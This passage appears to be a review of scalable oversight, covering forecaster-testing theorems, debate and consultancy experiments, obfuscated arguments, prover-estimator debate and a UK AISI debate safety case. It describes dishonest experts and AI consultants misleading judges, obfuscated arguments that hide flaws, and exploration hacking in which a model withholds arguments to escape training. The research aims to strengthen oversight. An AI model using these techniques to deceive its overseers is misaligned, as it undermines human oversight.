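The ratio is about 6.9 to 1 in favour of the first. If the tester was sure that exactly one of them was a true expert, and thought each equally likely, she should now be about 87% confident that it is the first.

However, she can't learn from the ratio whether either forecaster is informed. Someone who had known exactly which days would be wet would have beaten the first forecaster by 149 to 1. And if both forecasters knew nothing about the weather, but one said 80% every day and the other 20%, the ratio over the same ten days would be 4,096 to 1, far more decisive than before.

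Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. This score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster separated wet days from dry ones. Lower is better for all three. In the original example, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 (0 for calibration plus 0.16 for refinement), and the second's is 0.25 (0.09 plus 0.16). Their refinement scores are the same because neither distinguished one day from another. The first only had a better estimate of how often it rains, which anyone who knew it was the rainy season might also have had.

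Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain why an informed rival makes such a difference. Suppose a hidden coin toss each evening decides whether the next day's chance of rain is 80% or 20%. Someone who can't see the coin says 50%, which is the correct probability given what he knows. A test of one forecaster has to pass him, because 50% could be the true probability. But a rival who sees the coin says 80% or 20% each time. If the more likely weather occurs on eight days out of ten, the probability her forecasts gave to the whole sequence of weather is 6.9 times his after ten days, and more than 200 million times his after 100 days.

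*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses a different comparison, called cross-calibration. The tester groups the days by the pair of forecasts given. On days when one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, the frequency of rain can't match both, so if they disagree like this often enough, at least one fails. A true expert passes with certainty in the long run, and a pretender tested alongside a true expert fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

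If there is no true expert, a pretender who knows his rivals' strategies can again pass. A stricter version of the test prevents two pretenders from both passing, except on a small set of outcomes, but it fails some true experts, and a forecaster who passes may still be a pretender. It also assumes that pretenders don't coordinate their random choices, since otherwise they could act as one. Foster and Vohra's survey cites a related result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if no forecaster knows the truth, they can still independently produce forecasts that pass a test designed to select one who does. Comparing forecasters therefore solves the problem of adjudication, where one side is right, but not that of auditing, where there may be no true expert.

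### Ways around the result for one forecaster

The tester can avoid the impossibility result by dropping one of its assumptions. For example, she can require the forecaster to state his whole theory at the start, including what he would predict after every possible sequence of outcomes, and then use his predictions for sequences that didn't occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that rarely fails a true expert and that no pretender can be sure of passing. But Foster and Vohra warn that a pretender may take an extremely long time to fail. An honest forecaster might also be unable to state a whole theory, because he may not know the chance of rain on Friday until he has seen Thursday's weather.

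Another option is to restrict which theories the forecaster may offer. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider theories that let a forecaster eventually learn enough from data to make sharp predictions. The forecaster must name a date by which he will have learned enough. A true expert passes their test, and a pretender can't manipulate it.

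Only some restrictions on forecasts work. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem still holds if all probabilities must lie between 20% and 80%, but not if the tester bans forecasts between 40% and 60%. Banning the middle range can stop a pretender from hedging, but it also rules out a true expert whose honest answer is 50%. Stewart instead assumes the tester has some prior beliefs about how the world works, and shows that testing is generally possible if she accepts a small chance of failing a true expert, as judged by those beliefs.

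A pretender may also lack the computing power to calculate the strategy that would, in theory, let him pass. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, devised by Fortnow and Vohra, in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by a list of its possible factors. A forecaster fails if he doesn't give high probability to correct lists when they appear. To pass without knowing the true probabilities, he would have to factor large numbers efficiently, which is probably impossible on an ordinary computer. The test protects the judge only if the forecaster's computing power is limited, but the expert's advantage over her may be that he can compute far more than she can.

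Contracts can deter pretenders if they use a test that pretenders can't manipulate. Suppose the penalty is still £100,000 and the tester requires a whole theory. A true expert still has little chance of failing, so will accept the contract for a fee of £5,000. A pretender who judges the contract by its worst case expects to lose nearly £100,000 and refuses, but one willing to gamble might accept. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that contracts based on verifying a theory can't separate informed experts from uninformed ones, but some contracts based on refuting it can.

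Slow tests are a particular problem in finance. Foster and Vohra point out that money managers can look good for long periods by taking on a small risk of a large loss. A fund with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of surviving for ten years, and its manager can collect fees the whole time.

### One speaker and one fact to check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who has to decide now whether to accept a speaker's request. The speaker knows two facts and wants her to accept regardless of what they are, but she can check only one.

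In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his previous jobs, but she has time to interview only one former employer. Three candidates all claim to have done well in both jobs, but one did well in both, one only in the first, and one only in the second. If she rejects the claim without checking, she is wrong about the good candidate. If she interviews the first employer, she wrongly hires the candidate who did well only in the first job, and if she interviews the second, she wrongly hires the one who did well only in the second. Whatever she does, she is wrong about at least one of the three, so her chances of error for the three candidates add up to at least 1.

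If half of all candidates did well in each job, and performance in one job was independent of performance in the other, she makes the wrong decision at least a quarter of the time. She would do equally well by rejecting everyone. Glazer and Rubinstein show that with two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time.

Listening to the worker can still help the employer. Suppose his score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, the best she can do is check one job and hire him if the score is at least 1/2. She is then wrong 1/4 of the time. If she lets him choose which job she checks and hires him if the score is at least 2/3, she is wrong only 1/6 of the time, and no other rule does better.

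In 1/18 of cases she still rejects a good candidate, such as one with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, and in 1/9 of cases she hires a bad one, such as one with scores of 0.7 and 0.1. A candidate will always show her his better job, so she needs to ask for a score above 1/2.

Letting the speaker choose which fact the listener checks doesn't work as well when neither fact means much on its own. In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. The best rule is to make the lawyer say what each witness will reveal and then investigate one at random. A lying lawyer does best by lying about only one witness, so the judge has a 50% chance of catching him.

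### Advice that nobody can check

If the listener can't check anything the adviser says, economists call the advice "cheap talk". In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the case with one adviser. Suppose the best share of the consumer's savings to put into the fund is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The adviser knows the best share but wants her to invest 10 percentage points more. Each person's loss grows with the square of the gap between the share she invests and the share that person prefers.

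If the investor believed the adviser's exact figure, he would add 10 points to it. She would expect this and subtract them, so he would add more. He can credibly tell her only whether the best share is below or above 30%. She then invests the midpoint of the range he names, which is 15% for "below" and 65% for "above". If he knows the best share is exactly 30%, he wants her to invest 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so he has no reason to prefer either message. At any lower share he prefers to say "below", and at any higher share "above", so he tells the truth.

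He couldn't credibly tell her anything if he wanted her to invest at least 25 points too much, or as much as possible whatever the facts were. Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker also wants the same outcome whatever the facts are, which is why the employer's single check matters so much.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two advisers can do far better when there is more than one decision to make. Suppose the consumer also has to decide how much life insurance to buy. One adviser is biased only about the fund and the other only about insurance. She can ask each about the decision in which he has no stake, and both will tell the truth. More generally, if the advisers' biases point in different directions, she can usually find questions on which each shares her interests. But she has to know their biases, and both advisers have to know the facts. With only one decision, this method isn't available,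 and *A model of expertise* found that a second adviser biased in the same direction as the first adds nothing.

### From forecasts to arguments

The forecasting theorems leave open whether a layperson can check a detailed argument. The pretender in these theorems passes by spreading his bets over many possible outcomes, which an adviser can't do in forty pages recommending a single purchase. The tester also knows nothing about the subject and can't rule out any theory in advance. The consumer can reject the adviser's argument if its arithmetic is wrong or it contradicts itself, however the fund performs later.

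Some of the lessons do carry over. An expert who knows how the judge will check his argument can prepare it to pass, and a judge who is unwilling to risk rejecting sound work makes this easier. The judge may also learn something by asking about cases that haven't arisen, as in tests of whole theories. For example, the consumer could ask what the adviser would recommend if the fund's fee were twice as high, and see whether his answer fits the rest of his reasoning. None of the theorems shows how well this would work.

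Glazer and Rubinstein's model is closer to auditing because it has one speaker, one claim and a limited check. But their listener knows exactly which facts would justify accepting the claim, and she can verify one of them with certainty. The consumer can confirm the fund's fee with a phone call, but not its growth rate.

The forecasting tests are also designed to detect ignorance, but a malicious expert isn't ignorant. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that an informed expert reports what he knows. An adviser who knew the true probabilities could forecast honestly for years, pass every test, and then lie about the one fund that pays him a commission.

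## Experiments in which people check an argument step by step

The financial adviser's client can't judge forty pages of argument in an evening, but she could perhaps judge one paragraph, or whether one statement follows from another. If she divided the steps among enough other laypeople, together they might check an argument that none of them could check alone. Two groups of researchers tried versions of this idea with human experts and judges in 2019 and 2020. The experiments were small and are old by the standards of AI research, but they still matter because the researchers recorded in detail how stepwise checking fails, and later theorists have tried to fix those failures.

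### Film reviews, one step at a time

The research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020. In its experiment, an expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The judges had not read the review. That page of text was the experts' only advantage, but it gave Ought a right answer to compare with the judges' verdicts.

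The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a tree with several subclaims under the claim and quotations from the review under each subclaim. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

Each judge saw one step without the others. Some read a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought calls this method factored evaluation. Its weakest-link rule accepted a claim only if every step in the tree passed.

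A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates exceeded a chosen threshold, so a low percentile let the most sceptical judges decide. For example, if four judges gave a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail at a threshold of 50%.

Ought wrote trees for 51 reviews and got enough judgements on every step for 49 of them. Of those 49, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Ought also tested two other versions of each tree: the claim on its own, and the claim with quotations but no subclaims. People made 2,722 judgements across the three versions of the 49 trees. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

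| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the full trees, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims. Someone facing a malicious expert would most want to avoid accepting false claims, but the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

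Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each row, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. This can make judges look more reliable than they were. In the first row, judges saw only the claim, and when they had to guess, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. But some settings gave them perfect precision by accepting only two claims, both of which happened to be true.

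The full trees did best at the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, so a claim was usually rejected if even one judge strongly doubted it. At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 59%. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, precision was 60% and accuracy was 55%. Someone who had to choose the settings in advance could not have relied on the figures in the last row. Ought says this too, and adds that its results don't show whether subclaims helped at all compared with quotations alone.

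The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. Most of the useful information was in the lowest estimates. Nine of the trees for false claims contained a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims.

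A weakest-link rule also rejects more sound arguments as they get longer. If judges pass a sound step 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument with five steps passes 77% of the time, and one with 50 steps passes 8% of the time. Ought's full trees had about four steps on average. Ought hoped that laypeople would eventually spot-check long arguments from experts in fields the laypeople knew nothing about, but those laypeople would have to be much more reliable on each step than Ought's judges were.

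### Why false claims got through

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. (Nine false acceptances would make the precision 57%, slightly below the 60% that Ought reports for these settings.) In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. In eight of the nine, some steps were too complicated for the judges to assess properly.

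One tree, which Ought gives in simplified form, argued that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about the interpretation of Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
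- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge who saw one of these subclaims had to decide only whether the quotations supported it. The judge at the top of the tree saw the main claim and the four subclaims. None of the subclaims connects the reviewer's excitement to the political statement, and he was actually pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims still seem to support the main claim, because politics comes up in them three times and his excitement comes up once.

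The second expert had read the review and could have explained in a sentence that the reviewer's pleasure had nothing to do with politics. But the rules allowed him only to quote the review, which contained no passage to that effect, and judges overlooked the gap in the argument.

In another tree, the false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats" as a comment on their immaturity, but they were in their twenties. Details elsewhere in the review, such as one character's college degree, made their age clear but were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

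A financial adviser can exploit the same weakness. He could truthfully say that a fund has done well, that its fees have fallen and that many people his client's age have bought it. If several laypeople check one statement each, they may find them all correct without anyone asking whether the fund suits a client who needs her money back in two years.

Ought suggested letting the second expert object in his own words, with evidence. This might have helped with the film about China, but it would have made the judges more dependent on him. They already had his help in the original experiment, where he had read the whole review and wanted to expose errors. Ought never gave judges the evidence without his rebuttals, so nobody can tell how many false claims they would have caught on their own.

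The people arguing for the false claims were also Ought employees who understood the purpose of the experiment, and they chose claims they thought a small tree could support. They had nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, whereas a malicious expert would have more reason to look for the steps that judges get wrong.

### Pinning down a dishonest physicist

Barnes and colleagues gave their judges a harder task, using short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics* about concepts unfamiliar to the judges. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. An honest expert argued for the right answer and a dishonest expert argued for a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Choosing between two experts is adjudication, but the main difficulty was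 finding the fault in the dishonest expert's argument, which an auditor also has to do.

At first the experts could write whatever they liked. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest experts ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked their own questions to gain time. They also set up problems in misleading ways, so that each statement was true but the conclusion was false.

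The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each expert supported his position with two to four short claims and objected to particular claims by his opponent. Each new round covered only one of the disputes from the round before, until the judge had a narrow question to settle. Whoever won that question won the debate. To make the test demanding, they let the dishonest expert choose which dispute to pursue.

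Another problem with these rules was that short claims are often ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, one expert argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. When either half of his argument was attacked, the expert could switch to the meaning that made that half true. Explaining the switch to a judge took more words than the rules allowed.

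The researchers dealt with this by adding cross-examination. The honest expert may question a copy of his opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim, before he knew which half of the argument he would have to defend. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest expert attacks the conclusion that the water spills. If the copy says it includes the air, he points out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

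Developers can copy an AI system in this way, but with people the researchers had to approximate it, for example by having a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answer the question. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination greatly extends what a debate can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

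Cross-examination could also help someone auditing a single expert, because it requires copies of that expert but not a rival. She could ask several copies of a model what a term means and compare their answers. But in the experiments, an honest physicist decided what to ask. A layperson would have to notice for herself that "the iceberg" had two meanings and that the difference mattered.

*Debate update* lists further rules. One lets an expert dispute whether the other's claims support the conclusion, even if every claim is true. The critic in Ought's experiment could not make this objection. Another rule scores experts by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true. If a statement is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest expert says 99.99%, he will look better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. But with logarithmic scoring, he gains about 0.02 points relative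 to his opponent each time the statement is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so he does worse on average.

### A flaw that neither expert can find

None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Debate update* illustrates it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors.

The honest expert says the number has smaller factors, because a standard test shows that it isn't prime. He supports the test with two statements, that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test never calls a prime number composite. The dishonest expert says the number has no smaller factors, and also gives two statements, that it has no factors below some number X and that it has none above X.

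The honest expert knows that at least one of his opponent's statements is false. But he can't tell which one to challenge without knowing something about where the factors are, and finding that out would be a step towards a calculation that nobody can do. He can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest expert can say the same about the proof that the test works.

As the debate goes into finer detail, the judge repeatedly hears one expert say that a small statement is correct and the other say that it is probably correct but might not be. Every statement she checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every statement she checks in the dishonest one.

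She therefore learns very little from checking a few statements, as with any spot check for a single false step. If she starts out undecided and finds nothing wrong in 100 steps out of 10,000, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to only 50.3%. The honest expert's certainty that the argument is wrong doesn't help her, because his opponent claims to be just as certain.

The researchers thought this example would be manageable in practice. The proof about the test is much easier to examine than a search for factors, and the honest expert could probably explain that to the judge. But the researchers found that dishonest experts could also make obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions in the study, and these were much harder to tell from honest arguments.

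If a judge rejected every long argument that a single mistake would ruin, she could reject honest arguments too. The researchers wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 points before it was half written. The experts' biggest disagreement about any of the most detailed points was over whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest expert, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a point in physics that she had only just learned about.

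An honest expert may also be right for reasons that he can't explain to laypeople. He may have learned which approaches work by solving hundreds of similar problems. To justify his answer to a judge, he has to build a longer argument from simpler ideas, and he may be no better than the judge at finding mistakes in it. When a reader suggested that the expert could say his opponent's argument looked suspicious, Barnes replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the expert's suspicion might rest on the same kind of experience and be just as hard to justify.

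*Debate update* concludes that judges can trust only arguments in which they could find a flaw by searching at random. Such an argument must be either short enough to search or robust, meaning it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. The researchers believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

This conclusion removes much of the expected advantage of having a rival expert. If he can't say where the flaw is, the judge can only check steps at random, which she could do without him. The researchers make a similar point using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing power they require. They say that if the debaters have realistic computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where a single prover writes out a proof and a verifier checks it using random numbers. Another reader proposed that both experts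 write out their full arguments before the debate. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

### Making the expert find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond to this problem by changing who has to find a mistake. In earlier debates, Alice made an argument and Bob had to find the false step. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to find an estimate that is wrong. The debate goes like this:

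1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under discussion is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim down into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains points if these imply that she was right about his first estimate, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process starts again with that subclaim and Bob's estimate of it. The stakes rise in each round.
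5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Under the earlier rules, Bob would probably lose. Now he can say that each subclaim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true, so his estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, he will be wrong by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from an error that nobody can find.

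But an honest Alice has a similar difficulty if her argument needs all ten subclaims to be true. Bob can cast a little doubt on each, and together these doubts are enough to reject her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

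If ten subclaims all have to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one of them is false. Now suppose the claim is that most of 90 drug trials support a treatment, and 60 of them do. The claim fails only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. Even if the errors were arranged as harmfully as possible, each of the 60 would need a 25% chance of being wrong to make that certain, so ρ is 4. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim fails is at most 4%.

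An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims correctly. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with more computing power than hers can keep her average score low, even if her argument is unstable. The judge is therefore protected from false acceptances even if she doesn't know whether an argument is stable. This protection leads to false rejections, because the procedure turns down sound arguments that depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example, and suggest that computers could check those separately.

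The protection also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. In the proof, the bound on the computing power he needs contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

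When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes was impressed by the technical work. But she did not think it should much change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

### When the second expert needs no expertise

Li describes a simpler procedure for the same stable problems. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and she has to defend it the same way. A person judges the last and smallest claim.

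If Alice says that 60 of the 90 trials support the treatment, but most of the 90 don't, at least 15 of her 60 claims must be false. If Bob picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If the argument has three levels like this, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least 1 time in 64. A person judges one small claim in each run, so about 190 judgments would catch Alice 95% of the time, even though the whole argument could contain 729,000 such claims.

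A narrow majority is much harder to check. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one false paper would overturn the result, and Bob's chance of picking it is only 1 in 50. Over three levels, his chance falls to 1 in 125,000. Like Chen and colleagues, Li distrusts arguments this fragile when they rest on human judgement.

The guarantee applies to each individual question, unlike in prover-estimator debate, so it would also protect a consumer making only one decision. Bob only has to understand how Alice's subclaims combine, do a calculation and pick at random. He doesn't need to know whether any of the subclaims are true. A judge with a computer could do this herself, which would leave Alice as the only expert and turn the debate into an audit.

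Li also proves that no checker who treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. With d levels and sensitivity ρ at each level, such a checker needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements, even with help from an honest Bob. To get past this limit, she would have to know something about how people reach their judgements, such as which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

The procedure assumes that everyone agrees at the start on how the subclaims support the claim, and that people can easily verify this support. Ought's judges got this step wrong with the film about China, where the subclaims seemed to establish the conclusion but didn't. An expert who persuades the judge to accept the wrong list of subclaims can answer truthfully about each one and still deceive her.

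### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examines whether debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to train a system that does AI research inside a company. The institute itself judges the argument "not strong with current techniques".

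One gap in the sketch concerns stability, which means that small errors in people's judgements don't change the final answer. The sketch depends on this being true for most research questions, but UK AISI left the space for evidence of it blank. Its list of open problems includes whether debate can work without stability and whether an unstable argument can be made stable. Li's later result makes it look unlikely that debate can work without stability while the protocol treats human judgement as a black box.

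Ambiguity is another open problem. An expert could use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another elsewhere, as the dishonest physicist did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate can't, because nobody compares the branches of the argument. UK AISI hopes that future protocols will combine the two methods.

The sketch also assumes that training has made both debaters argue as well as they can. A model could prevent this by deliberately withholding some good arguments, so that training never reinforces them. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and says it does not yet know how to rule it out.

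Even if all of this worked, the result would depend on the people who judge the smallest claims. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but biases they share won't. UK AISI expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. It proposes trial debates on questions with known answers, although people who do well on those may do worse when nobody can verify the answer.

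Giving people more of the record to check doesn't necessarily help. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors full records of research projects. The auditors did not tell deliberately corrupted research from honest research significantly better than chance.

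## Experiments in which people hear one adviser who may be lying

Most people who consult an expert listen, ask a few questions and make up their minds. They don't break his argument into steps or hire a critic to attack it. Consultancy experiments reproduce this situation. The judge can usually question the expert, and she decides what to believe without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

Researchers usually include consultancy only as a baseline, to show how much better judges do after a debate. But it is the closest of the standard laboratory procedures to auditing. The experimenters know the right answer and make the expert argue for a wrong one about half the time, so they can count how often judges accept false claims and how often they reject true ones.

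Consultancy still differs from auditing in two ways. The judge chooses between two answers, so rejecting one means endorsing the other, whereas a consumer can turn down a fund without knowing of a better one. The expert also has to defend whichever answer the experimenters give him, but a malicious adviser would choose a lie he expected to get away with. These experiments therefore probably make checking a malicious adviser look easier than it is.

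### Stories that only the expert had read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges difficult questions about long stories they had not read. Human experts had the full text and could show the judges short quotes that the judges knew were genuine. Judges were right 74% of the time after hearing one expert argue for an answer (consultancy) and 84% of the time after hearing two experts argue for opposing answers (debate).

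A judge who believed every consultant would have scored about 50%, so 74% is fairly encouraging for auditing. But the judges could understand any passage the consultant showed them, and the consultant could not invent evidence. The consumer might read a genuine passage about discount rates without knowing whether it supported the adviser's conclusion.

Even with these advantages, a consultant could mislead the judge by choosing what to show her. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in consultancy to consultants who withheld the relevant evidence. A verified quote proves that a passage exists, but it doesn't show the judge the rest of the story.

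In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts, again with hidden texts and verified quotes. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% of the time without help. The researchers also made some experts more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that seemed most convincing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in a later review, *Confirmation bias*, that judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants, which made their verdicts less accurate.

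Persuasiveness lowers accuracy because it raises acceptance of false claims more than acceptance of true ones, which is already high. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If half the claims are true, she is right 75% of the time. A more persuasive expert might raise these acceptance rates to 95% and 60%, and she would then be right only 67.5% of the time.

### Listeners who believed right and wrong advisers alike

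The judges in these two studies knew nothing about the stories beforehand, but people often already have opinions about the subjects they take advice on. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how such opinions affect people's judgement. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The experts were copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and cited sources for their arguments. Judges could question them over three rounds.

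In 448 debate sessions, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancy sessions, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Grouping the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right shows why the conversations didn't help:

| Consultant's claim | Sessions | Judge agreed with it beforehand | Judge agreed with it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

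The judges' agreement with the consultant rose by 22 percentage points when he was right and by 24 points when he was wrong. They could tell true claims from false ones to some extent, but they could do this just as well before the conversation. Afterwards they accepted 63% of the false claims and rejected 16% of the true ones.

Judges with mainstream views did worst. When they began with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, they kept their answer in only about 40% of 76 sessions. Sceptical judges in the same position kept theirs 61% of the time. Sceptical judges' overall accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy, while mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%.

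The judges' confidence was also a poor guide. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancy. They could have scored 0.25 by saying they were 50% sure every time. After debate the score was 0.231, only slightly better than that. (Each person judged several claims, so these results depend on fewer independent opinions than the number of sessions suggests.)

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. For example, judges had to say whether a British fusion experiment, the Joint European Torus, had set an energy record or had failed to produce any fusion. Each person judged one question. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 0-to-100 scale. Among the 92 who read a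 debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% and average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

About 20% of the people in each group changed from a wrong answer to the right one. But 22.5% of those who heard a consultant changed from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 4% of those who read a debate. The consultant was a lone expert, so nobody was there to contradict him when he was wrong.

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. But the main result for auditing agrees with the COVID-19 study: after questioning one adviser who was wrong half the time, people were no more accurate than before, and in this study they were also much more confident.

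### Deferring to the adviser can look like checking him

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people talk to an unreliable language model while answering hard questions. People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone, which suggested that they had caught some of the model's mistakes.

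In the published version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they already knew the answers to and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. People did best when they didn't talk to the model.

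This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, getting about 65 right. The model gets 70 right, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the questions she knows and those she doesn't. If she answers the 30 she knows and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. But she has accepted all 21 of the model's wrong answers to questions she couldn't answer herself.

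A malicious expert would tell the truth about the 30 questions the non-expert can answer and lie about the others. The non-expert's strategy also becomes less useful as models improve, because her 30 answers add nothing to a model that can already answer every question she can.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern however people made their decisions. On a second test, about long stories that people didn't have time to read, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between a conversation's length and its result. They point out that people couldn't have known the answers to these questions in advance. They claim only that the strategy may explain part of the original success.

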